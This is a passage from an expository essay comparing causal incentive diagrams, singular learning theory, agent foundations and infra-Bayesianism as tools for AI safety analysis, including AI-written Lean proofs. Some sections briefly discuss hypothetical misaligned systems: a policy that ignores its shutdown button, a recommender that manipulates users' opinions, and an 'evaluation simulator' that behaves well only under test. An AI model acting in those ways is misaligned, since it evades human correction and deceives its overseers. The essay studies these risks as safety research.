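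I wouldn't dismiss the theory for this reason. Gradient descent clearly reaches some solutions more often than others that fit equally well, and it is useful to have a measurable quantity that might explain why. But the example of the simpler, misaligned policy shows that a low coefficient isn't evidence of good values.

### Theoretical and applied learning paths

Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, offers separate paths for newcomers in its guide *Learn about SLT*. The applied path assumes a background in machine learning but not in algebraic geometry. Newcomers on this path read about the estimator, work through demonstration notebooks, read plain summaries of research papers and then try the method on their own models.

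The theoretical path assumes a background in mathematics, "esp. algebraic geometry", physics or statistical learning theory. It begins with Carroll's introductory sequence and a set of pen-and-paper exercises, since the guide warns that "reading is not enough". It then moves on to Watanabe's 2022 review and two textbooks. The 2009 book contains the full proofs, and the guide describes it as "not an easy book to read". Chapters 2 to 5 introduce the necessary background from other fields "rather quickly" before the main proofs in chapter 6. The 2018 book is more approachable and has many exercises, but it uses some technical results from the 2009 book without proving them.

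Using the estimator therefore takes programming and statistics, because a user has to load a model, run the sampler and judge whether it has settled. This is probably harder than using PyCID, which gives the correct list of incentives for any diagram. The estimator's output depends on settings the user has to choose, and for most networks there is no right answer to compare it with.

Anyone who knows some calculus can verify the two areas at the start of this section, but checking the theory's general theorems takes graduate mathematics from several fields. Even a reader who takes Hironaka's theorem on trust, as Watanabe does, needs to understand manifolds, complex analysis and the convergence of random functions.

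Extending the theory with new measurements is easier than proving new theorems. Someone on the applied path can discover something new by measuring how the coefficient changes during training, as Lau and colleagues did by varying the learning rate, without proving anything about singularities. The exact algorithm for two parameters uses *Puiseux series*, which are power series with fractional exponents, and its proof bounds how many terms of the series the algorithm needs. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues could apply the algorithm to a larger network by freezing all but two of its weights, provided the error is equivalent to a polynomial.

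## How well people learn path rules, and what AI proof tools change

Reading lists and stated prerequisites show what teachers expect newcomers to need, but not how well newcomers do. No study seems to have compared how people learn the four toolkits, or even tested learners on incentive diagrams alone. The closest evidence comes from psychology and from health research, where many people draw causal graphs and apply the same path rules. This evidence helps to show which parts of the diagrams are hard, but it can't show that the other three theories are harder, because nobody seems to have collected similar data on their learners.

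### Judging independence without the rules

People who haven't learned d-separation often misjudge which facts bear on each other. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, gave 112 undergraduates verbal descriptions of simple systems. One was an economy with four causal links:

- interest rates → trade deficit
- interest rates → retirement savings
- trade deficit → job mobility
- retirement savings → job mobility

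Suppose a student knows that interest rates are low and has to estimate the probability that retirement savings are high. News about the trade deficit should not change the estimate, because both paths between the trade deficit and retirement savings are blocked. Interest rates are the known middle node of a fork on one path, and job mobility, which the student knows nothing about, is a collider on the other.

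The students' estimates moved anyway, by an average of 9.6 points out of 100 when every cause made its effect more likely. When one of the four causes instead prevented its effect, the average shift was only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The arrows are the same in both versions, so d-separation gives the same answer for both. Rehder's explanation is that people start from a case that fits the whole story, such as one where all four things happen, and then consider only a few alternatives. If one link is preventive, no case fits the whole story, so nothing biases the starting point.

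People also make mistakes with colliders. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 undergraduates on questions about two independent causes of one effect, like the burglar and the earthquake. When told the effect had happened, the students rated one cause only about 10 points less likely if the other was present than if it was absent, while most models showed a much larger drop. The questions gave no base rates, so the correct drop can't be calculated. But when it isn't known whether the effect happened, learning about one cause shouldn't change the estimate of the other. Most models' answers followed this rule, while the students' answers often broke it.

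None of these students had to learn path rules first, so the results show that the rules need teaching, not that they are hard to teach. The teaching can be short. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) covers the subject in under 3,000 words. In *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning*, Scheines, Easterday and Danks gave students about a month of training in a college course and concluded from pilot studies that the students could "quickly be taught to (appear to) be quite rational".

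### Drawing the diagram is harder than reading it

Scheines and his co-authors had taught causal reasoning to hundreds of students over almost a decade. Turning a messy situation into a sensible set of variables seemed to be the hardest skill to teach and to learn. For example, "has blond hair" and "has curly hair" can't be two values of one variable, because a person can have both.

Choosing the arrows is also difficult, even for researchers. *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues) reports 400 responses to a survey advertised on Twitter in 2019, mostly to epidemiologists and other health researchers. More than two-thirds of respondents had formal training in causal graphs. Only half knew that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, although those with training did better. Respondents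 most often named deciding which arrows to omit as the hardest part of building a graph. People who volunteer for such a survey probably know more about causal graphs than their colleagues do, so the true figures may be worse.

A second question asked which of two graphs would allow an error-free estimate of a causal effect. The intended answer was chosen in 62% of responses, and training made essentially no difference. Barnard-Mayers and colleagues later learned that neither answer was exactly correct. They wrote that researchers' understanding of complex graphs, including their own, needs more study.

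Published diagrams are much larger than the ones used to teach incentive analysis. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles, 144 of which made a graph available. The median graph had 12 nodes and 29 arrows. A graph with 12 nodes and no cycles can have up to 66 arrows, so one with 29 leaves out 37, and each missing arrow is a strong assumption. The grade predictor, with seven nodes and seven arrows, leaves out 14. Only eight of the 144 articles cited evidence for any of their arrows, and none reported checking the graph against the data. Even counting is error-prone at this size, and the reviewers' first counts of nodes or arrows were wrong for 56 of the graphs.

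Health researchers mainly use path rules to decide which variables to *adjust* for, or hold fixed when they compare people. If smokers drink more coffee and have more heart disease, a study of coffee and heart disease should compare smokers with smokers, which blocks the fork. Smoking is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the two things under study.

Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, checked whether researchers follow their own diagrams. They found 72 diagrams in four leading journals, and in 39 cases (54%) the study's adjustments didn't match its diagram. Most of the mismatches have explanations other than mistakes with path rules, so 54% is not an error rate for those rules. In 19 cases the researchers left out at least one confounder they had drawn, usually because they lacked the data. In 23 cases they adjusted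 for something extra, and in seven of these the extra variable wasn't in the diagram.

That leaves 16 cases in which researchers adjusted for a variable in their diagram that was not a confounder. So at most about 22% of the 72 diagrams show this kind of misreading, and some of those adjustments may have been deliberate, because holding another cause of the disease fixed can make an estimate more precise. But 50 of the 72 diagrams came with no stated evidence for their arrows. More of the documented weaknesses are in how researchers choose and justify arrows than in how they read paths, although over half of the respondents to Barnard-Mayers and colleagues named collider bias as one of the hardest things to spot.

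*Enhancing Economic Literacy through Causal Diagrams* (2025), a small classroom study, is less encouraging about how well the skill of drawing lasts. It followed ten economics students through three exercises. All ten were better at identifying the direction of causal links in the second exercise than in the first, after the teachers switched to a smaller diagram and supplied the relevant textbook passages. But in the third exercise, several students couldn't redraw a diagram whose solution they had seen in the second.

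Mistakes like these matter for incentive analysis because one missing arrow can reverse the result. In the grade predictor, gender had no effect on grades, so the diagram admitted no response incentive on gender. Suppose that gender does affect education at this university, but the analyst forgot the arrow between them. Adding it opens the path gender → education → grade → accuracy, so gender becomes a useful input and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. PyCID would analyse either diagram correctly, but it couldn't check which one matched the university.

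Unlike epidemiologists, AI developers built part of the system they are drawing. They usually know what a model takes as input, so they can be fairly confident about the arrows into its decision. They don't have this advantage when they draw how a recommender's posts affect its users' opinions.

Language models might help people read or draw diagrams, though the evidence is better for reading. The models that Dettki and colleagues tested mostly reasoned well about causal structures described to them. But they made less allowance than people did for causes the description left out, and drawing a diagram requires looking for those causes.

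### Proofs that a computer can check

The other theories have harder proofs, but AI can now do much of the work of writing and checking them. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude began a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Claude used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished in 11 days, after writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

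Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude didn't have to discover the theorem's main ideas. But that proof draws on several areas of graduate mathematics, and the 18 lemmas in the appendices on value of information are few compared with 29,500.

Researchers have also started using computers to check the theory behind causal diagrams. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the reason that d-separation works "often unintuitive" and offer a new explanation based on computer security. In a secure program, changing a secret input should not change what an outsider can see. The researchers define a similar property for causal models without using probability, and prove in the proof checker Rocq that it holds exactly when d-separation does.

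Other projects cover related results. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) packages its checked proofs as a library and demonstrates it on a chain of three variables. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) uses Lean to verify that setting a variable by force corresponds to cutting the arrows into it. These are foundations for incentive analysis, but someone would still have to add decisions, utilities and the four incentives.

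Shared libraries make later work easier. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes AI agents that do research on causal inference and check their proofs in Lean. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) soon used the CausalSmith library to verify its central argument in about 900 lines.

Singular learning theory doesn't seem to have a comparable library yet. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Lean's main mathematics library contains a good deal of analysis and probability, and Claude formalised large amounts of algebra while working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

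### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a theorem states what its author meant. It warns about gaps in a proof and, on request, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. But *CausalSmith* explains that Lean can't detect some faults, so a person or another program has to find them by reading the statement.

The faulty 1999 proof about value of information contains one mistake that Lean would catch and another that it would miss. Lean would have rejected the step from dependence to usefulness, because dependence doesn't imply usefulness. But the test, taken literally, ruled out every observation, so it was useless but trivially complete, and Lean would accept a very short proof of its completeness. Asking for a proof of soundness as well would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to ask for one.

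If AI can write the proof and Lean can check it, a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true no longer has to follow every step. They still have to understand the statement and its definitions. I expect these tools to help most with theories whose statements are much simpler than their proofs.

Singular learning theory is a good candidate. A student can understand its volume law from the sum and product models, but the proof needs resolution of singularities. The theorem about FairBot is similar. Its conclusion, that both programs cooperate, is easy to understand, but a reader who wants to confirm that the formal version means this still has to learn how arithmetic can describe its own proofs.

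AI proof tools should help less with infra-Bayesianism, because even its general definitions take graduate mathematics, and a reader who doesn't understand them can't tell what Lean has verified. The tools also save less work on incentive diagrams with one decision, because a patient undergraduate can already check those proofs. They should help more with the long proofs for several decisions, where most of the difficulty is bookkeeping that a computer can do well.

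AI proof tools probably reduce some of the diagrams' advantage, mostly over singular learning theory and logic, but only for checking whether a proof is right. A researcher who wants to adapt a proof usually needs to know why it works, and few people will learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true by reading 13 million lines of Lean.

AI tools should have less effect on the lead that graphical criteria have in ease of use. Software already traces the paths, and drawing the right diagram is still the hard part. For the other theories, a language model can explain the ideas to a beginner, run the software and write out the calculations. This may help a newcomer to singular learning theory more than someone who only needs PyCID, but the newcomer still has to judge whether to trust an estimated learning coefficient.

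### Choosing what to work on

Proving new results should also take less work when the problem is already well defined. One example is the open question about Lee and Bareinboim's test for value of information. An AI system could search for models that show each condition is necessary, or for a diagram where one isn't, and Lean could verify the answer. The same goes for any precise conjecture in the other theories.

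Research also requires deciding which questions and definitions are worth pursuing, and AI has been much less impressive at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

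To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. The final test uses only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Before discussion and filtering, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. So judging research is hard for people too, and the 77% applies to relatively clear cases.

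Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

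The researchers and the models might both do better under other conditions. One commenter on *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and notes that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The proposals were for experiments, not new mathematics. A model that judges experiments badly might be better at judging definitions, particularly if it can try to prove things with them.

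Still, if AI makes proofs much easier but not judgement, it will most help theories whose researchers already know what they want to prove. Agent foundations would then benefit less than the difficulty of its logic suggests, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Apart from its easy proofs, incentive analysis has the advantage that one small example, like the chess program, can be enough to expose a poor definition.

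## What the diagrams cannot express

The path tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. Suppose the coin in the guessing game lands heads with probability 0.999 instead of 0.5. An agent that can't see the coin guesses heads every time and earns 0.999 on average, while an agent that sees it earns 1. Seeing this coin is therefore worth only 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the fair coin. The arrows are the same for both coins, so the path test gives the same answer, that the diagram admits value of information.

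### Weak incentives

The strength of an incentive can matter for safety. Suppose an AI system earns 1 if it works when nobody presses its shutdown button and stops when somebody does, and 0 otherwise. Somebody presses the button in one run out of 1,000. Every optimal policy obeys the button, so the system has the response incentive its designers wanted. But a policy that ignores the button still earns 0.999 on average, and a training process that stops 0.1% short of the best possible score could produce it.

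A weak incentive isn't always safe to ignore, though. If there is no penalty for looking at the coin, a perfect optimiser will look whether it gains 0.5, as with the fair coin, or only 0.001, as with the biased one. If the penalty is 0.01, it will look only at the fair coin. An analyst therefore needs to know the size of the penalty and how close to optimal the system is, but the arrows don't show either.

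In their 2023 post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can only show whether an agent has an incentive to respond. They leave measuring how much influence an agent has to future work.

This is a limit of the path tests, not of causal models. A structural causal influence model includes the coin's probability, so anyone can calculate the 0.001 from it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes the environment, a fully specified model with functions and probabilities, from the causal diagram, a compact summary that the learner keeps. The path tests use only the diagram, so they are quick but can't produce quantities like the 0.001.

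### Diagrams with too many arrows

The path tests can rule out an incentive only if some arrows are missing. The grade predictor's graph has seven nodes and seven arrows. If we put the nodes in the order race, gender, high school, predicted grade, education, grade, accuracy, and draw an arrow from each node to every later one, the graph has 21 arrows and none are missing, because any further arrow would create a cycle.

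Race, gender and high school now admit value of information, a response incentive and value of control. Education and grade admit value of control and an instrumental control incentive, because the prediction might affect how well the university teaches the student. The tests still rule out a few incentives, but only ones that the order of events makes impossible. The model can't influence an applicant's race, for example, or respond to a grade the student hasn't earned yet.

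An analyst who doesn't know whether one variable affects another has to draw the arrow, and each added arrow can reduce the number of conclusions the diagram supports. Numbers can help, because many of the arrows may represent almost no influence. But the analyst then needs probabilities for each node under every combination of its parents' values. If each variable has two values and the university already knows how it scores predictions, the original diagram needs eight probabilities and the one with the added arrows needs 55.

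Everitt and colleagues state some of these limits at the end of *Agent Incentives*. They write that their results won't help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives", and that the analyst has to know the causal structure. They add that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships".

For example, suppose two recommenders, A and B, each publish one post a day in an order that varies, and whichever posts later copies the other. The arrow should run from A's post to B's when A posts first, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Drawing both arrows creates a cycle. The analyst could replace the two nodes with "earlier post" and "later post" and add a node for which system went first. But then no single node represents A's post on every day, and the tests only give results for nodes.

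### Programs linked by a theorem

It is also hard to draw two FairBots, the programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. An arrow from each program's choice to the other's would create a cycle. Those arrows would also be inaccurate, because neither program waits for the other to move. Each one reads the other's code, so a better diagram has these arrows:

- first program's code → first program's choice
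- first program's code → second program's choice
- second program's code → first program's choice
- second program's code → second program's choice
- first program's choice → first program's payoff
- second program's choice → first program's payoff

This diagram has no cycles. If the analyst treats the first program's code as the decision, the diagram contains the path first program's code → second program's choice → first program's payoff, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the second program's choice. This is correct, since someone who writes a program for others to read may gain by shaping how those others respond.

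The arrows in the diagram stay the same if DefectBot replaces one of two FairBots, but the remaining FairBot never cooperates with DefectBot. The outcome depends on the function that turns two pieces of code into a choice, and the arrows are easy to draw because all the logic is in that function. A causal model can include the function, but someone still has to work out its value, which for two FairBots requires Löb's theorem.

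The diagram is harder to draw when the code is fixed and the agent is deciding what to do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. If someone forces only the agent to defect, the agent gains. But the same code determines both moves, so both players do better if it produces cooperation than if it produces defection.

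In an ordinary causal diagram, the source code is a common cause of the two moves, and no arrow connects them. MacDermott and colleagues also draw a version with an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's, which they call *logical* rather than physical causation. Changing the policy in this version means changing what the code produces everywhere it runs. People can often imagine such a change, but MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain how to discover its effects by observation or experiment. Explaining that would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

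*Discovering Agents* advises modellers to choose variables so that no value of one logically rules out a value of another. The twins' moves break this rule, because one twin can't cooperate while the other defects.

Exact links of this kind can also make variables independent in ways that a diagram's paths do not show. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both twins receive code that cooperates or code that defects. The code's output, the agent's move and the twin's move then always match. Knowing one of them reveals the other two, so each pair is independent given the third. d-separation can show this only if no arrow joins any two of them, because a path made of a single arrow cannot be blocked. But a diagram without arrows would imply that the three are unrelated.

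Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues (2024) state the general problem in *Factored space models*. When some variables are exact functions of others, there is generally no causal graph whose paths match the independences exactly. They propose a different kind of model that represents both exact and random relationships. The problem does limited harm to incentive analysis, because a diagram with too many arrows still gives correct negative verdicts, though fewer of them.

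### A question that depends on the bettor's policy

The betting game with Omega, the predictor, leads to another cycle. The player hears the question before betting, so an arrow runs from the question to the bet. Omega picks the question by predicting the bet, which suggests an arrow in the other direction. The analyst can avoid the cycle by adding a node for the player's policy, since Omega only needs to know how the player would bet on each question. The diagram then has these arrows:

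- policy → question
- policy → bet
- answers → question
- question → bet
- question → winnings
- answers → winnings
- bet → winnings

MacDermott and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, that an accurate prediction depend on the agent's policy and not on its decision. They illustrate the reason with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player sees two open boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor put the million in the second box if it expected the player to take only that box.

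If the prediction is about what the player will do, the player can always make it false by taking both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. The contradiction disappears if the predictor instead predicts what the player would do on seeing the second box full. This player would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second one empty.

The player's average winnings depend heavily on their policy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who always takes both boxes averages $11,000, while one who takes only the second box when it is full, and both otherwise, averages about $990,000. Yet a player who already sees that the second box is full can get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

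The path tests give different answers depending on which node the analyst treats as the decision. If the decision is the policy, a path runs from it through the prediction to the money, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. If the decision is which boxes to take, no such path exists. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), problems like this one have led to decades of debate without a consensus. The diagram shows where the two sides disagree, but it can't settle which is right.

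Sjölander also says that a causal diagram without further specification is "merely a heuristic device". That seems too harsh for the path tests, whose theorems cover every way of filling in the functions and probabilities. The description is fairer for a problem like Newcomb's, where the answer depends on exactly what the agent is choosing.

Even with a policy node, the diagram doesn't fully capture the betting game, because a structural causal influence model requires a single probability distribution for how Omega picks the question, and Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, doesn't have one. The analyst could draw Omega as a second player who wants Ingrid to lose, but the diagram would then represent a game, and the tests for a single agent wouldn't apply. Benthall and Lujan define causal decision models in which some starting variables have no probabilities, but the analyst would still have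 to add a rule such as "assume the worst".

### Mechanised causal graphs

*Discovering Agents* extends the idea of a policy node with *mechanised causal graphs*, in which every ordinary node has a *mechanism variable* that determines how the node depends on its parents. A coin's mechanism is its probability of landing heads, and a decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another shows that the second adapts to changes in the first.

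In the paper's first example, a mouse starts on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses to step left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so it learns to choose right.

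After the mouse has learned to step right, it still does so if someone moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. But if someone puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials from then on, the mouse learns to step left. The single move is an intervention on the cheese, while the lasting change is an intervention on its mechanism. Because the mouse's policy adapts to the lasting change, an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. A similar arrow runs from the ice's mechanism to the policy, since a mouse that usually slipped the wrong way would learn to step away from the cheese.

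Learners who know Koller and Milch's s-reachability test can already find many of these arrows. *Discovering Agents* proves that, under its assumptions, a policy adapts to a node's mechanism exactly when the node passes that test.

The extra nodes show an ambiguity in the redesigned recommender, which earns its reward from predicted clicks. Suppose its engineers train the click predictor on records of past users. If posts changed people's opinions differently, the records would change, and so would the predictor and, in turn, the policy the recommender learns. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from there to the policy.

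The recommender can therefore adapt to how its posts change people's opinions, even though the ordinary diagram has no path from those opinions to predicted clicks. If the engineers train the predictor in a way that avoids this, the arrow between the two mechanisms disappears, but the ordinary diagram does not change. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". It says analysts can trust the path tests only if no mechanism other than a policy has an incoming arrow.

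The betting game also fails this condition. Omega's way of choosing the question is the question's mechanism, and it depends on the player's policy.

Mechanised graphs solve a real problem, but they take more effort to learn. The lawn diagram grows from five nodes to ten, and a learner has to distinguish a one-off change from a lasting change that the agent can adapt to. The mechanisms can also form cycles when two players' policies depend on each other. A model with cycles may have no solution, one solution or several, so the learner needs some game theory to interpret it.

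It can also be unclear which variables are mechanisms. A LessWrong commentary on *Discovering Agents* objects that the formalism gives no way to decide. It argues that the recommender's model of the user is really a mechanism, although the diagram shows it as an ordinary node. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the procedure for finding agents detects one in the mouse example if the model includes mechanism variables, but finds none in essentially the same model without them. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that needs only an ordinary causal model.

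### An actor and a critic

The path tests can also miss an incentive that belongs to two parts of a system together. *Actor-critic* algorithms, a common type of reinforcement learning, have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor wants a high score, and the critic wants its scores to match the actual rewards. For one action, the arrows are:

- action → state
- state → reward
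- action → score
- critic's scoring rule → score
- score → critic's accuracy
- reward → critic's accuracy

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for ending up on the left and 3 for ending up on the right. The critic learns these values, and the actor chooses to go right. If someone swaps the rewards and training continues, the critic learns the new values and the actor goes left. The system behaves as if it were trying to control where the robot ends up.

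The test for an instrumental control incentive doesn't detect this. The actor's utility is the score, and no path runs from the action through the state to the score. The critic chooses the scoring rule, which affects the critic's accuracy only through the score. According to *Discovering Agents*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, raised a version of this puzzle in 2019.

The test is right about the actor if the critic stays fixed, and vice versa. If the critic's scores never changed, the actor would have no incentive to influence where the robot ended up. But the critic adapts, and the mechanised graph shows this with arrows from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy and from the critic's policy to the actor's.

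A simpler solution is to draw the actor and critic as a single agent that wants reward. The diagram is then action → state → reward, and the test finds the expected incentive on the state. *Discovering Agents* suggested this diagram, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) later showed why the simplification is legitimate. Under its criterion, changing the mechanisms in the detailed model and translating the result into the simple model must agree with making the corresponding change in the simple model directly. The paper proves that the single-agent diagram meets this criterion and that its agent maximises reward.

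The proposition comes after 15 definitions, including ones for cyclic models and for translating interventions between models, whereas the original path test can be stated in one sentence. A learner can use the single-agent diagram without reading the proof, but needs some judgement to know when such a simplification is safe.

It isn't always safe to treat a group as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They treated each country as one agent and tried to predict how pollution would change if the citizens' preferences changed. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the error by 89% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

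### Solutions with the same score

The path tests also can't predict which of several equally good solutions training will find. In the product model from singular learning theory, which predicts *abx*, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect if the correct prediction is always 0. If the analyst treats the prediction as the decision, all these settings are the same policy, so the diagram doesn't distinguish them. If the analyst instead treats the setting as the decision, there are infinitely many optimal decisions, and there is a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds.

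The choice of parameter values can matter later. Suppose the correct prediction changes to *x*/4 and engineers continue training by gradient descent. A model that starts at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 can learn this, because a small increase in *a* reduces the error. A model that starts with both parameters at exactly 0 does not change during training, because a small change to either one alone leaves the error the same.

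Singular learning theory can at least indicate which settings a Bayesian learner would favour. Settings with an error below 0.00000001 cover about 53 times as much area in the square where *a* and *b* are both below 0.1 as in the equally large square where *a* is below 0.1 and *b* is above 0.9. A learner that starts out regarding all settings as equally likely will therefore favour the first square, where later training may be slow.

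Adding numbers to the causal model doesn't distinguish the tied solutions, because they all have the same expected utility. The analyst could add nodes for the starting parameters and the training data, with arrows to the final setting, but the hard part would again be in the function behind those arrows, which is the training process itself.

*Discovering Agents* avoids the question by assuming that each agent lists all its policies in a fixed order and picks the first optimal one. This assumption is reasonable in a proof about which variables an agent adapts to, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether training will produce the honest weather reporter or the evaluation simulator, which earn the same reward. In a footnote to their post, Everitt and colleagues list the choice of learning algorithm and computational constraints among the other influences on behaviour.

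### The same design question in the other theories

None of the other three theories gives a designer a quick answer about incentives. If the recommender's designers want to know whether rewarding predicted clicks would remove the incentive to influence users' opinions, they can use incentive analysis to draw both designs and compare the paths before they build anything. They also have to check how the click predictor learns, but the mechanised graph shows them what to look for.

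The logic behind FairBot applies to programs whose choices depend on what they can prove. An ordinary recommender doesn't work this way, and the theory has no standard test for whether changing users' opinions is a means to more clicks.

Infra-Bayesianism can be used to find good policies when part of the environment is unknown. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers bounds on regret and an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for a limited number of steps. The designers could compute a policy for each objective and check whether it polarises users. But they would first need a detailed model of those users, and the policy alone wouldn't show whether polarisation was a means to more clicks or a side effect.

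Singular learning theory would be more useful once the designers had trained a recommender. They could estimate its learning coefficient, which measures how complex its solution is, and compare it with others. A manipulative recommender might be simpler than a harmless one, but the designers couldn't tell from the coefficient that it was manipulative.

In a comment on a post by zac_kenton, Everitt wrote that the primary value of work on causal influence diagrams is "conceptual clarification". The recommender is a good example, because a dispute about one missing arrow showed that its safety depends on how engineers train the click predictor. They can check the training method by reading the code, without measuring any incentive.
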